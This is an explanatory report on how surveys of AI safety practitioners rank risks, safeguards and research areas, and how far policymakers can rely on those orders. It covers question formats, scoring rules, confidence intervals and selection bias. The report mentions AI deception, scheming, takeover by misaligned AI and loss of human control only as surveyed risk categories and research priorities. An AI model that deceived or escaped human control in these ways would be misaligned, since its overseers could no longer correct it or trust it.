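# What Surveys and Rankings by AI Safety Practitioners Can and Cannot Tell Policymakers

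## What is an elicited ranking, and how does it reach policymakers?

An elicited ranking is a list of risks, protective measures or research areas, ordered by collecting people's judgments rather than measuring outcomes. Governments, research funders and standards bodies often encounter these rankings in AI policy because many of the harms under discussion have not happened yet or have happened too rarely to measure. The judgments often come from safety practitioners, who work to reduce risks from AI in companies, universities, governments or non-profits.

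*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, is a typical example. It reports answers about risks, timelines and funding that attendees gave before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future). In one question, attendees picked up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations ranked highest.

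Technical research's tenth place on that list is, by itself, a weak reason for a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget to move money from laboratories to campaign groups and think tanks. The question was about additional resources, so respondents who thought technical research was vital but already well funded had reason to leave it out. Respondents could also pick only three options, so technical research could have placed tenth whether it was almost everyone's fourth choice or most respondents wanted to cut it.

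Organisers of such exercises also consult machine-learning researchers at large, who build and study AI systems but mostly do not work on safety. The largest survey of this wider group, by the research project AI Impacts, draws on thousands of authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a smaller survey, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

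Policy specialists know how governments and armed forces make decisions and what they can enforce. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the results of a 2026 survey of such specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The respondents ranged from former under secretaries in the US government to retired flag officers, and numbered 111 according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Superforecasters are generalists consulted for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, not for knowledge of AI. A headline that begins "experts say" may refer to any of these groups, and one person can belong to two of them.

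### From answers to an order

Organisers can build a ranking from several kinds of question, and the kind they choose determines what the order can mean.

Agreement scales are common. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues used one in 2023 for *New Survey*, which covers companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts and 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%. Respondents marked how far they agreed with 50 statements about practices the companies should follow, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The answers can be ranked in more than one way. The main chart orders the practices by how many people strongly agreed, while the appendix orders them by average score. All 50 practices averaged above zero, so even the lowest-ranked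 one had net support.

Scores work in much the same way, except that respondents rate a quantity such as concern or desired funding. The summit survey also asked respondents to rate each category of risk on a scale from "much less" to "much more" resources. Respondents could ask for more of everything. One reader of the results suspected that some did, while others assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to give something a lower rating, in which case the average mixes answers to two different questions.

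Pick-three questions make respondents choose, but they don't record what respondents think about the items they leave out. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) had experts rate each safeguard and also choose their preferred combination. The leading measures drew agreement from more than 60% of respondents and appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. The same measures led on both counts, which is better evidence of support than either result alone.

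Organisers can also require a complete ordering from first to last, or ask each respondent to divide a budget among the options. The same opinions can produce different results depending on the format, as an invented example shows. Five people divide 100 points among research areas A, B and C. Three of them give A 50, B 45 and C 5. The other two give A nothing, B 60 and C 40. If the organisers asked for a single favourite instead, A would win by three votes to two. The budgets average 30 points for A, 51 for B and 19 for C, so B wins easily. A complete ordering also favours B, but only narrowly, with an average position of 1.6 against 1.8 for A, because positions don't show whether an option was a close second or a distant third.

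Finally, organisers can ask for probabilities. The summit attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey wave from May and June 2026 in which panel members gave the probability that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Sorting events by these probabilities ranks them only by likelihood, so the result is narrower than most priority lists but much clearer.

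### Three claims in one list

Respondents can rank an item on a priority list by how likely and how severe they think a harm is, by what they think a given measure would achieve, or by what they think matters most. They usually combine all three judgments and report only the resulting rank.

Even the claim about harm has two parts, likelihood and severity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against dismissing unlikely events, since a very severe but improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one. For example, a 50% chance of an accident that kills ten people means five expected deaths, while a 1% chance of one that kills 10,000 means a hundred. A respondent who sorts by likelihood will rank the first accident higher, and one who sorts by expected deaths will rank the second higher. A question about "concern" lets respondents rank by either.

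How much a measure would achieve is a separate question from how serious the danger is, because a grave danger may have no affordable remedy, or somebody else may already be dealing with it. One summit attendee wanted less of the community's money to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it in the near term. Another said that all the issues were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected how neglected each one was. The group as a whole gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, yet leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). These two results are consistent, but a minister would be wrong to read the spending preference as an estimate of the danger.

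Respondents make value judgments when they weigh deaths against lost liberties, or people alive now against later generations, and expertise in AI gives them no special authority over those choices. The statements in the 2023 survey all had the form "AGI labs should...". A respondent who agrees with such a statement may believe that the practice works, that it has few drawbacks, or that companies owe it to the public regardless of what it achieves.

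### What it would mean for a ranking to be right

Accuracy is closeness to what actually happens. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 20%, about one in five occurs. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

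Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose forecasters answer five questions about the coming year, and one of the five events happens.

| Forecast | Squared gap, event that happened | Squared gap, each of the other four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for the event that happened, 10% for each of the others | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
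| 20% for every event | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% for every event | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 20% each time was perfectly calibrated, since one event in five occurred, but did not distinguish between the events and so scored ten times worse than the forecaster in the top row. The forecaster who ruled everything out was right about four of the five events but still did worse than the one who said 20%, because the score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Five questions are far too few to judge a real forecaster.

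Most elicited rankings cannot receive a score of this kind. If someone had only ranked the five events by likelihood and put the one that happened first, the order would have been right, but nobody could tell whether they gave that event an 80% or an 8% chance. That difference is large for a government deciding whether to act. "Companies should commission outside audits" cannot be scored because it does not describe an event. The summit's question about 2100 does ask for a probability, but the answer will come too late to be useful, and attendees' comments show that they took "disempowerment" to mean different things. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated policy is adopted, comes closest to making a claim about a policy's effects testable against later events.

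### Documented uses in policy

Surveys of this kind often have the stated aim of informing regulation. There is little evidence that they have done so, and the best-documented cases involve broader groups of experts than safety practitioners alone.

The clearest case is the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an advisory body set up by the Secretary-General. A UN office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for it in May 2024. The experts rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were that harms in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The report includes the full chart, with damage to information integrity at the top and unintended actions by AI systems, including loss of human control, near the bottom. In the text, the advisory body concluded from the poll that there was a general "sense of urgency" and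 that perceptions varied by region and gender.

The advisory body kept some caveats in the main text, where it called the results a snapshot of perceptions. A footnote and an annex contain the more important caveat, that the organisers built their sampling frame (the list from which they drew invitations) using their own office's and the advisory body's networks, then added people whom early respondents had referred. The annex's account of the fieldwork does not give the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Although the 18 months ended in November 2025, nobody can check the ranking against events, because "concerned" is not a probability and the question did not define a measure of "substantially more serious".

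It is hard to establish how much the poll influenced the advisory body. The body's seven recommendations were for institutions, such as a scientific panel, a global fund and an AI office, and none depends on which of the 14 risks ranked first. The panel now exists, and the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July. But the poll was a small part of the material the advisory body gathered, which also included 18 expert sessions and more than 250 written submissions.

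The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, used a survey of its expert group on AI futures to help prepare a policy paper. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that members discussed early results of a survey on future benefits, risks and solutions in September 2023. By its fifth meeting, the group had used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and it planned a report on the ten most important of each (OECD, 2024). The published paper, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, has ten of each. Its abstract credits research and expert insights but does not mention the survey. Someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell how much of the cut from 38 risks to ten came from members'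 answers and how much from drafting.

Caveats were better preserved when the people who ran the survey also wrote the policy paper. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues, including OECD staff, ran an expert survey alongside a public consultation on the levels of risk or capability at which companies should have to take extra precautions. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part, but only 116 completed the questionnaire of 98 statements, so the later percentages rest on fewer answers than the earlier ones. The executive summary acknowledges that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, because it asked so much about them but never whether they were appropriate. It also gives the experts' points of disagreement, which a single ranked list would have concealed, as much prominence as their points of agreement.

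There is less evidence that policymakers used the 2023 survey of AGI safety practices, whose respondents come much closer to being safety practitioners. Its researchers, mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed uses for it in the EU's AI Act, British regulation and international risk-management standards. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* states that the results "were shared widely among policymakers in the EU and UK", but names no policy document that relied on them. For a different GovAI paper, on regulating the most advanced models, the same passage cites expert testimony before the US House and Senate.

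The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) appeared five months after the survey results and covers several of the same practices, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults). This overlap is weak evidence that the survey influenced the document, because the government also drew on companies, academics and civil society, and several companies already followed some of the practices. GovAI was also sending British officials memos and seconding staff to the responsible department. The government stated that its list was not in order of importance.

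Other official and semi-official documents also give no numbered ranking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes for policymakers the research that more than 100 contributors to a government-organised exchange considered urgent. Its executive summary reports a high level of agreement but gives no tally. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes in words how experts disagree about loss of control: some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

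## What have practitioners ranked highest, and how firm is the order?

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran five surveys in which safety practitioners and experts in neighbouring fields rated, or chose among, practices, safeguards and research areas. The two earliest are already dated. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports answers that experts gave about six weeks after the release of GPT-4. The experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* answered in August 2024, when the largest models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Schuett and colleagues collected views on thresholds in autumn 2024. Specialists rated technical research areas between December 2024 and March 2025 for *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think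 tank. The summit survey followed in February 2026.

| Survey | Items | Answers | What sets the order | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 50 practices for AGI companies | 51 of 92 invited | Average agreement, −2 to +2 | Risk assessment before deployment (1.90) |
| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024 | 27 safeguards | 76 of 303 invited | Share agreeing that the safeguard would reduce a given harm | Incident reports and sharing of security information (70–91%) |
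| Schuett and colleagues, 2025 | 98 statements about thresholds | 166 of 379 invited | Average agreement, −2 to +2 | Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 105 technical research areas | 53 of 515 invited | Importance × tractability, at most 25 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow (21.25) |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 14 sub-fields | 58 attendees | Share picking the sub-field among up to three | Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, China–US relations |

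### What came out on top

On average, 85% of the 2023 respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Tests for dangerous capabilities came second (1.88), followed by outside audits and safety restrictions on the use of models (both 1.80) and outside red teams (1.76). Telling other AI companies before releasing a powerful model came last (0.44) and was the only practice without majority support. A rule against releasing models far more capable than any existing one also scored low (0.64). The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows 13 to 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many of the 20 optional statements they answered in addition to the 30 compulsory ones.

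*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* asked experts a narrower question, whether each safeguard would reduce four kinds of harm named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats such as chemical and biological weapons, and discrimination. The researchers told them to assume that the law required the safeguard, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. High ratings therefore show what experts thought a safeguard could do under good conditions. Risk assessment before deployment (70–86%) and outside audits (62–87%) came close behind incident reports. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their preferred combination of ten safeguards. A ban on high-stakes uses did better in the combinations than in the single ratings, while access for outside researchers did worse. The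 researchers warn that such shifts may reflect inconsistent answers to a complex questionnaire.

The statements about thresholds drew much more open disagreement. Schuett and colleagues found that respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They also opposed letting governments set them alone (−0.42) and having a single threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model (−0.53). The claim that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set ranked second among the 98 statements (1.54). It is a warning about the process, whereas the top statement is a recommendation about what thresholds should be like, so their order doesn't show what respondents would prioritize.

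In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, six of the ten highest-ranked research areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities, and most of the lowest-ranked areas concern the mathematical theory of deep learning. Respondents chose one or more of 20 fields that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's average importance and tractability ratings to get a "promise" score. They ranked 76 areas by this score and excluded another 29 that had too few ratings.

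The summit attendees placed technical safety research tenth of 14 sub-fields. They also scored categories of risk from −2 to +2. They most wanted extra resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover (+0.78), in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

### Why the lists cannot be merged

Policymakers cannot combine the scores from the five lists into a single ranking, because an average agreement of 1.90, a promise score of 21.25 and a 15% share of attendees have no common unit. Converting the scores to ranks would remove the units, but there is a deeper problem: respondents were ordering different things.

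The IAPS survey and the summit survey seem to conflict most sharply, but they gave respondents different options to rate. O'Brien and colleagues left governance and policy out of their list so that they could compare technical areas in detail, which means none of the summit survey's four leading sub-fields could have appeared on it. The summit survey had a single option for all technical safety research. Someone could therefore rate tests for deceptive AI as the best technical investment and, without contradiction, think that the next dollar should go to diplomacy between China and the United States.

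Surveys can also rank the same kind of work highly in response to different questions. O'Brien and colleagues write that their result corroborates earlier surveys in which tests for dangerous capabilities ranked highly, and they cite the 2023 survey. But the 2023 respondents said that companies should run such tests, while the IAPS respondents said that more research on them would be valuable. The two results are compatible, but neither replicates the other. A company may have a duty to run tests that already work well and need little new research, and research money may be most useful where the tests are still too crude for a regulator to require.

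The results of the 2023 and 2024 surveys match most closely, with respondents in both rating outside audits and risk assessment before deployment highly. The 2024 result adds some support to the earlier one because the sample included specialists in elections, infrastructure and discrimination, and because the researchers asked about effectiveness instead of what companies should do. But it is weaker than independent confirmation. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which reports the 2024 survey, cites the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of its 27 safeguards, and the two research teams share a member.

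### How much one rating can change

Since the lists cannot be combined, each order has to stand on its own. The IAPS ranking is the easiest to check, because O'Brien and colleagues printed the number of ratings next to each average. Its top six areas are these:

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
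| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

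Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its average importance rating would have been 14/3 and its score 14/3 × 4.25 = 19.83, which would have put it third. A 3 from one of them would have lowered the score to 13/3 × 4.25 = 18.42 and put the area sixth, outside the five that the executive summary presents as the highest-ranking.

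A missing answer could have had a similar effect. Four people rated the area's tractability, so at least one of them did not rate its importance. If that person had given it a 3, its average importance rating would have been 4.50 and the area would have tied with tests of cyberattack capabilities for fourth place.

Different people also rated different areas, so an area's score depends partly on how generous its raters were. A few enthusiasts in one field can raise the scores of all its areas. All five areas in the field of multi-agent interactions, which concerns AI systems that deal with one another, finished in the top 18, but each average came from between five and seven people. Those high ranks may reflect the field's promise or generous raters. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own research.

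The published top 15 also contains a slip that affects its use as a shortlist. According to the text, every area on the list averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the areas in 11th and 12th place averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Applying the stated rule still gives 15 areas, with those two replaced by one on transparency and communication between AI systems and another on aligning AI with diverse values.

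### How wide are the intervals around a rank?

Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, measures how fragile an order is overall, which changing one answer by hand cannot do. For the 2023 survey, an analyst would draw 51 respondents at random from the 51 who answered, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst would then recalculate the averages and ranks, and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of a practice's ranks is its rank interval. A practice published in third place might, for instance, have an interval from first to ninth.

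According to *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018), published ranks are very uncertain but rarely come with confidence intervals. Schuett and colleagues did chart intervals around the average scores of their 50 practices, and readers can use these to judge the ranks.

Resampling can make a ranking look firmer than it is when items are nearly tied. Suppose two practices have equal support among all experts, but the first leads by chance in one survey, by one and a half standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in an estimate). Because every resample is drawn from that survey, the first practice leads in about 93% of them, even though a new survey would be just as likely to put the second ahead. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, warns that simple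 resampling makes rank intervals too narrow in such cases. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using resampling for ranks at all, because the differences between institutions tend to be small.

Resampling also fails for the top area in the IAPS survey, which received three ratings, all of them 5. Every resample averages 5.00, so the method would show no uncertainty about the area's importance.

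Statisticians have proposed two main remedies. One is to draw smaller resamples, which vary more and so make chance leads look less certain. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) does this for a ranking of schools, with resamples about a third the size of the original data. The other remedy is to compare items in pairs and count how many are clearly ahead of a given item and how many are clearly behind it. If four of 50 items are clearly ahead and 30 are clearly behind, the item ranks somewhere between fifth and 20th. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) develops this approach for vote shares, so the method suits surveys that ask for a single favourite.

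To trust the whole list, a reader also needs all the comparisons to be right at once. With 50 separate 95% intervals, two or three will miss the true rank on average, even if the method works perfectly. The intervals must be wider to give 95% confidence that they cover all 50 true ranks together.

In a rough pairwise check of the 2023 survey, risk assessment before deployment, which ranked first, is within two standard errors of every practice from second to tenth. Outside audits and safety restrictions are tied, with 92 points each from 51 people, and less than 0.002 of a point separates sixth place from eighth. The check treats the answers to different statements as independent. But the same people answered them, and people who agree strongly with one statement probably tend to agree with others, so the real uncertainty about the gaps may be somewhat smaller.

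A reader could also reasonably object to treating the 51 respondents as a small sample from a large population, since Schuett and colleagues argue that the 92 people they invited included many of the leading experts in a small field. If those 92 were the whole population and the 51 who replied were a random selection from it, the standard errors would shrink by about a third. Even then, first place would not be clearly ahead of the next three. Intervals of this kind also cannot account for differences between the people who replied and those who did not.

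In the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues give the variance, a measure of how far ratings spread around their average, for the areas with the most and the least agreement. This allows approximate 95% intervals for the scores, again treating the two averages as independent:

| Research area | Published place | Score | Approximate interval | Places with scores in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
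| Oversight of AI agents | 4 | 19.70 | 16.9 to 22.5 | 1 to 16 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 6 | 18.59 | 17.0 to 20.2 | 3 to 16 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 13.06 | 8.2 to 17.9 | 11 to 71 |

Hidden capabilities drew more ratings than any other area, and the raters agreed closely, but the interval for its rank still covers about 14 places. The 12 raters of verifiable architectures (AI systems built so that their safety can be proved) disagreed sharply about tractability. Their ratings had a variance of 2.97, compared with a little over 4 for an equal split between 1s and 5s, so the average of 3.33 is a poor guide to what a typical rater thought.

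### Why multiplying the averages causes trouble

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability so that only areas that did well on both would rank highly. That aim is sensible, but multiplying the ratings treats them as amounts, when they are labels for degrees of agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. A respondent can "strongly agree" that two areas would significantly reduce severe harm while thinking that one would save a hundred times as many lives as the other.

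The choice of numbers for the labels also affects the ranking. If the scale ran from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", instead of from 1 to 5, access control for AI systems, now in 44th place, would fall behind tamper-proof hardware, now in 48th, even though no respondent's opinion had changed. The score for access control would go from 13.06 to 6.56, and the score for tamper-proof hardware from 12.76 to 6.61.

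Multiplying importance by tractability would give absurd results on the −2 to +2 scale used in the 2023 survey. Research on the geometry of training, which came last of the 76 areas, averaged 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. On the −2 to +2 scale, these scores become −1.00 and −0.67, and their product is +0.67. Access control, which respondents considered among the most important areas but hard to advance with $10 million, would score 1.75 × −0.25 = −0.44. It would therefore rank below the geometry of training, which respondents rated below the midpoint on both questions.

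Multiplying averages also hides whether the same raters scored an area high on both importance and tractability. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for both, and another gives it 1 for both. The averages are 3 and 3, so the score is 9. The score is also 9 if one rater gives it 5 for importance and 1 for tractability and the other does the reverse, even though neither rater then thinks the area is both important and tractable. Multiplying each rater's two answers before averaging would give 13 in the first case and 5 in the second.

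Access control and verifiable architectures both score 13.06, but for different reasons. Raters saw access control as very important (4.75) but doubted that $10 million would do much (2.75), which might interest a government able to spend far more. Verifiable architectures had middling averages because experts disagreed. O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for what a single score hides by separately listing important areas with low tractability. Funders with large budgets will learn more from that list than from the overall ranking.

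### The same ballots, different winners

Even with many respondents and no multiplication, the rule for combining individual opinions into a group ranking can determine which option ranks first. In this invented example, 11 experts rank four safeguards.

| Experts | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Outside audits | Whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Bug bounties |
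| 4 | Incident reporting | Bug bounties | Whistleblower protection | Outside audits |
| 2 | Whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Bug bounties | Outside audits |

Outside audits received the most first-choice votes, with five, followed by incident reporting with four and whistleblower protection with two. But incident reporting had the best average rank, at 2.09, with whistleblower protection close to it at 2.18 and audits well behind at 2.64.

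Under pairwise majority, the organiser compares the safeguards two at a time and counts how many experts prefer each. Whistleblower protection wins every comparison, although only two experts put it first. It beats audits by six to five, and both incident reporting and bug bounties by seven to four.

If the experts instead picked their top three, as summit attendees could, audits would come last. Five experts would include audits, six would include bug bounties, and all 11 would include the other two safeguards. A safeguard that some respondents rank first and many rank last does well when only first choices count, but badly when respondents can name several.

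Removing an unpopular option can also change the winner. No expert ranked bug bounties first. If the organisers had left them off the list and the experts had kept the other three options in the same order, whistleblower protection would have had the best average rank, at 1.82, against 2.09 for each of the other two. Incident reporting led on the full list only because four experts ranked bug bounties below it but above whistleblower protection.

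Which of these rules is best depends on the purpose. Counting first choices suits a decision to fund one project that needs committed supporters. Pairwise majority is better for finding an option that most people would prefer to each alternative, but it sometimes finds no winner. With three experts and three options, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each by two votes to one. Average rank always gives an order, but that order can change when other options are added to the list or removed from it.

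The choice of ranking rule affected the order in the 2023 survey. One statement was that companies should not release the full workings of powerful models for anyone to download and modify unless they can show that doing so is safe. It ranked 20th of the 50 practices by the share of respondents who strongly agreed, but 37th by average agreement, because 14% disagreed, more than for almost any other practice. A government would place it in the upper half if it wanted measures with strong backing, but near the bottom if it wanted measures with few opponents.

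### What survives

The broad tiers are much more reliable than the exact ranks. In the 2023 survey, each of the ten highest practices is at least 3.9 standard errors ahead of each of the five lowest, so resampling the respondents would almost never put one of the bottom five above one of the top ten. The top ten include risk assessment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teams. The bottom five include advance notice to governments and to other AI companies. These lower-ranked practices also had support, but it was weaker.

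The thresholds survey separates the top of its ranking from the bottom more clearly, because respondents rejected some statements outright. On a four-point scale, the demand that outsiders be able to verify thresholds averaged about three points higher than the idea that AI companies should set them alone. The standard error of each statement's average is at most about 0.09, far smaller than that gap. But it is too large to order the top five statements, whose averages run from 1.46 to 1.56.

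The 2024 survey also gives better support for a set of priorities than for their order. It lists eight priority safeguards, each of which drew majority agreement for all four kinds of harm and appeared often in the preferred combinations. With 76 respondents, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is wide enough to cover many of the differences among the eight. Readers can have some confidence that experts thought incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection would help, but little confidence that any one of them is best.

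In the IAPS survey, the areas with the best-supported ratings ranked sixth and 14th. Hidden capabilities had 16 ratings on each question, and methods for evaluating AI had 14 for importance and 15 for tractability. Raters agreed closely about both. A funder therefore has better evidence for these areas than for the top-ranked area, which had only three raters. The lowest-ranked areas also had only three raters each, but those raters had chosen the theory of deep learning as their own field and still gave its areas low marks for reducing severe harm. People who rate their own subject poorly have less obvious reason for bias than people who rate it highly.

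The order of a list is usually least informative in the middle. In the 2023 survey, the 15 practices ranked 22nd to 36th have averages between 1.29 and 1.43, and their typical standard error is as large as that whole range. A ministry that adopted the top 25 practices would require information security that can resist intelligence agencies (average 1.40) but not risk committees on company boards (1.39).

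## Who answers, and how far does that move the result?

A selection effect is a difference between the answers obtained and those of the wider group, caused by who gets into the sample. Confidence intervals cannot correct for it, and more answers don't help if the same kinds of people keep getting in. Selection begins when people decide whether to work on AI safety. It continues as organisers draw up the invitation list, respondents nominate colleagues, only some invitees reply, and those who reply choose which items to rate.

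### Joining the field

A survey of AI safety researchers can give a higher estimate of risk than a survey of all AI researchers because worried people are more likely to enter the field, even if nobody learns anything or changes their mind. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the chance of some catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 1%, so the average is 3.9%. If half of the worried researchers go into AI safety, but only one in 20 of the others do, the field has 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. Its average estimate is then (50 × 30% + 45 × 1%) / 95, or about 16%, which is about four times the average for all 1,000.

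The median moves even more, from 1% among all the researchers to 30% inside the field, because worried members make up just over half of the field. The table shows the effect of other joining rates.

| How likely the worried are to join, compared with the rest | Worried share of the field | Average estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as likely | 1% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 3.9% | 1% |
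| Twice as likely | 18% | 6.3% | 1% |
| Five times as likely | 36% | 11.4% | 1% |
| Ten times as likely | 53% | 16.3% | 30% |

Real opinions are spread out rather than concentrated at two points, so a real median would move more gradually. The tenfold ratio is only an illustration. People also choose jobs for the salary, the location and interesting technical problems, which would weaken the link between worry and career.

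Someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, so a survey of AI developers could understate concern by leaving such people out. Academics are a selected group too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 event held by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a reputation for promising too much. The field responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. Academics' caution about catastrophic risk may therefore partly reflect what their profession rewards, which makes them a poor neutral baseline for judging safety practitioners.

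### Getting onto the list

For their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered leading experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society. Researchers who reject the field's main assumptions were unlikely to be chosen this way. But a random sample of computer scientists would have included many people who had never run or studied a test for dangerous capabilities, and their views on such tests would have been worth less. Selection bias is a greater concern for the summit survey. One reader of its results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas.

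O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a much broader group in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The team at University College London (UCL) collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them. This removes the organisers' judgment about who is an expert, but it also widens "AI researcher" to include scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. A quarter of respondents did not say that their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

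When a survey recruits from a mixed list, one group can also be much smaller than the total suggests. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety with which Field was affiliated. Their average ratings on the survey's nine statements, such as 1.86 and 4.29, all match whole numbers divided by seven, so the column for safety researchers almost certainly represents seven people.

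Nominations can tilt a list further. Suppose organisers start with five worried experts and five unworried ones. Each worried expert suggests three colleagues who share the worry, while each unworried expert, less interested in the topic, suggests one who doesn't. The list now has 20 worried people and ten unworried ones, so an even split has become two to one before anyone answers a question. The UN advisory body's poll added people through such referrals. Referrals help find specialists who don't publish, but organisers can measure the tilt only if they record who nominated whom.

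### What silence can hide

Of the 51 people who answered the 2023 survey, 50 (98%) agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model. The other 41 invitees did not reply, so support among all 92 could be anywhere from 54% (50/92), if all 41 disagreed, to 99% (91/92), if all 41 agreed.

These are worst-case bounds. If a share r of invitees replies and a share p of those agrees, support among all invitees lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The width of this range is the share who did not reply.

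| Result | Those who answered | Possible range among all invited |
|---|---|---|
| 98% support risk assessment before deployment | 51 of 92 | 54% to 99% |
| 77% agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 111 of 1,090 | 8% to 98% |
| 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI | 3,718 of 99,516 | 0.1% to 96% |

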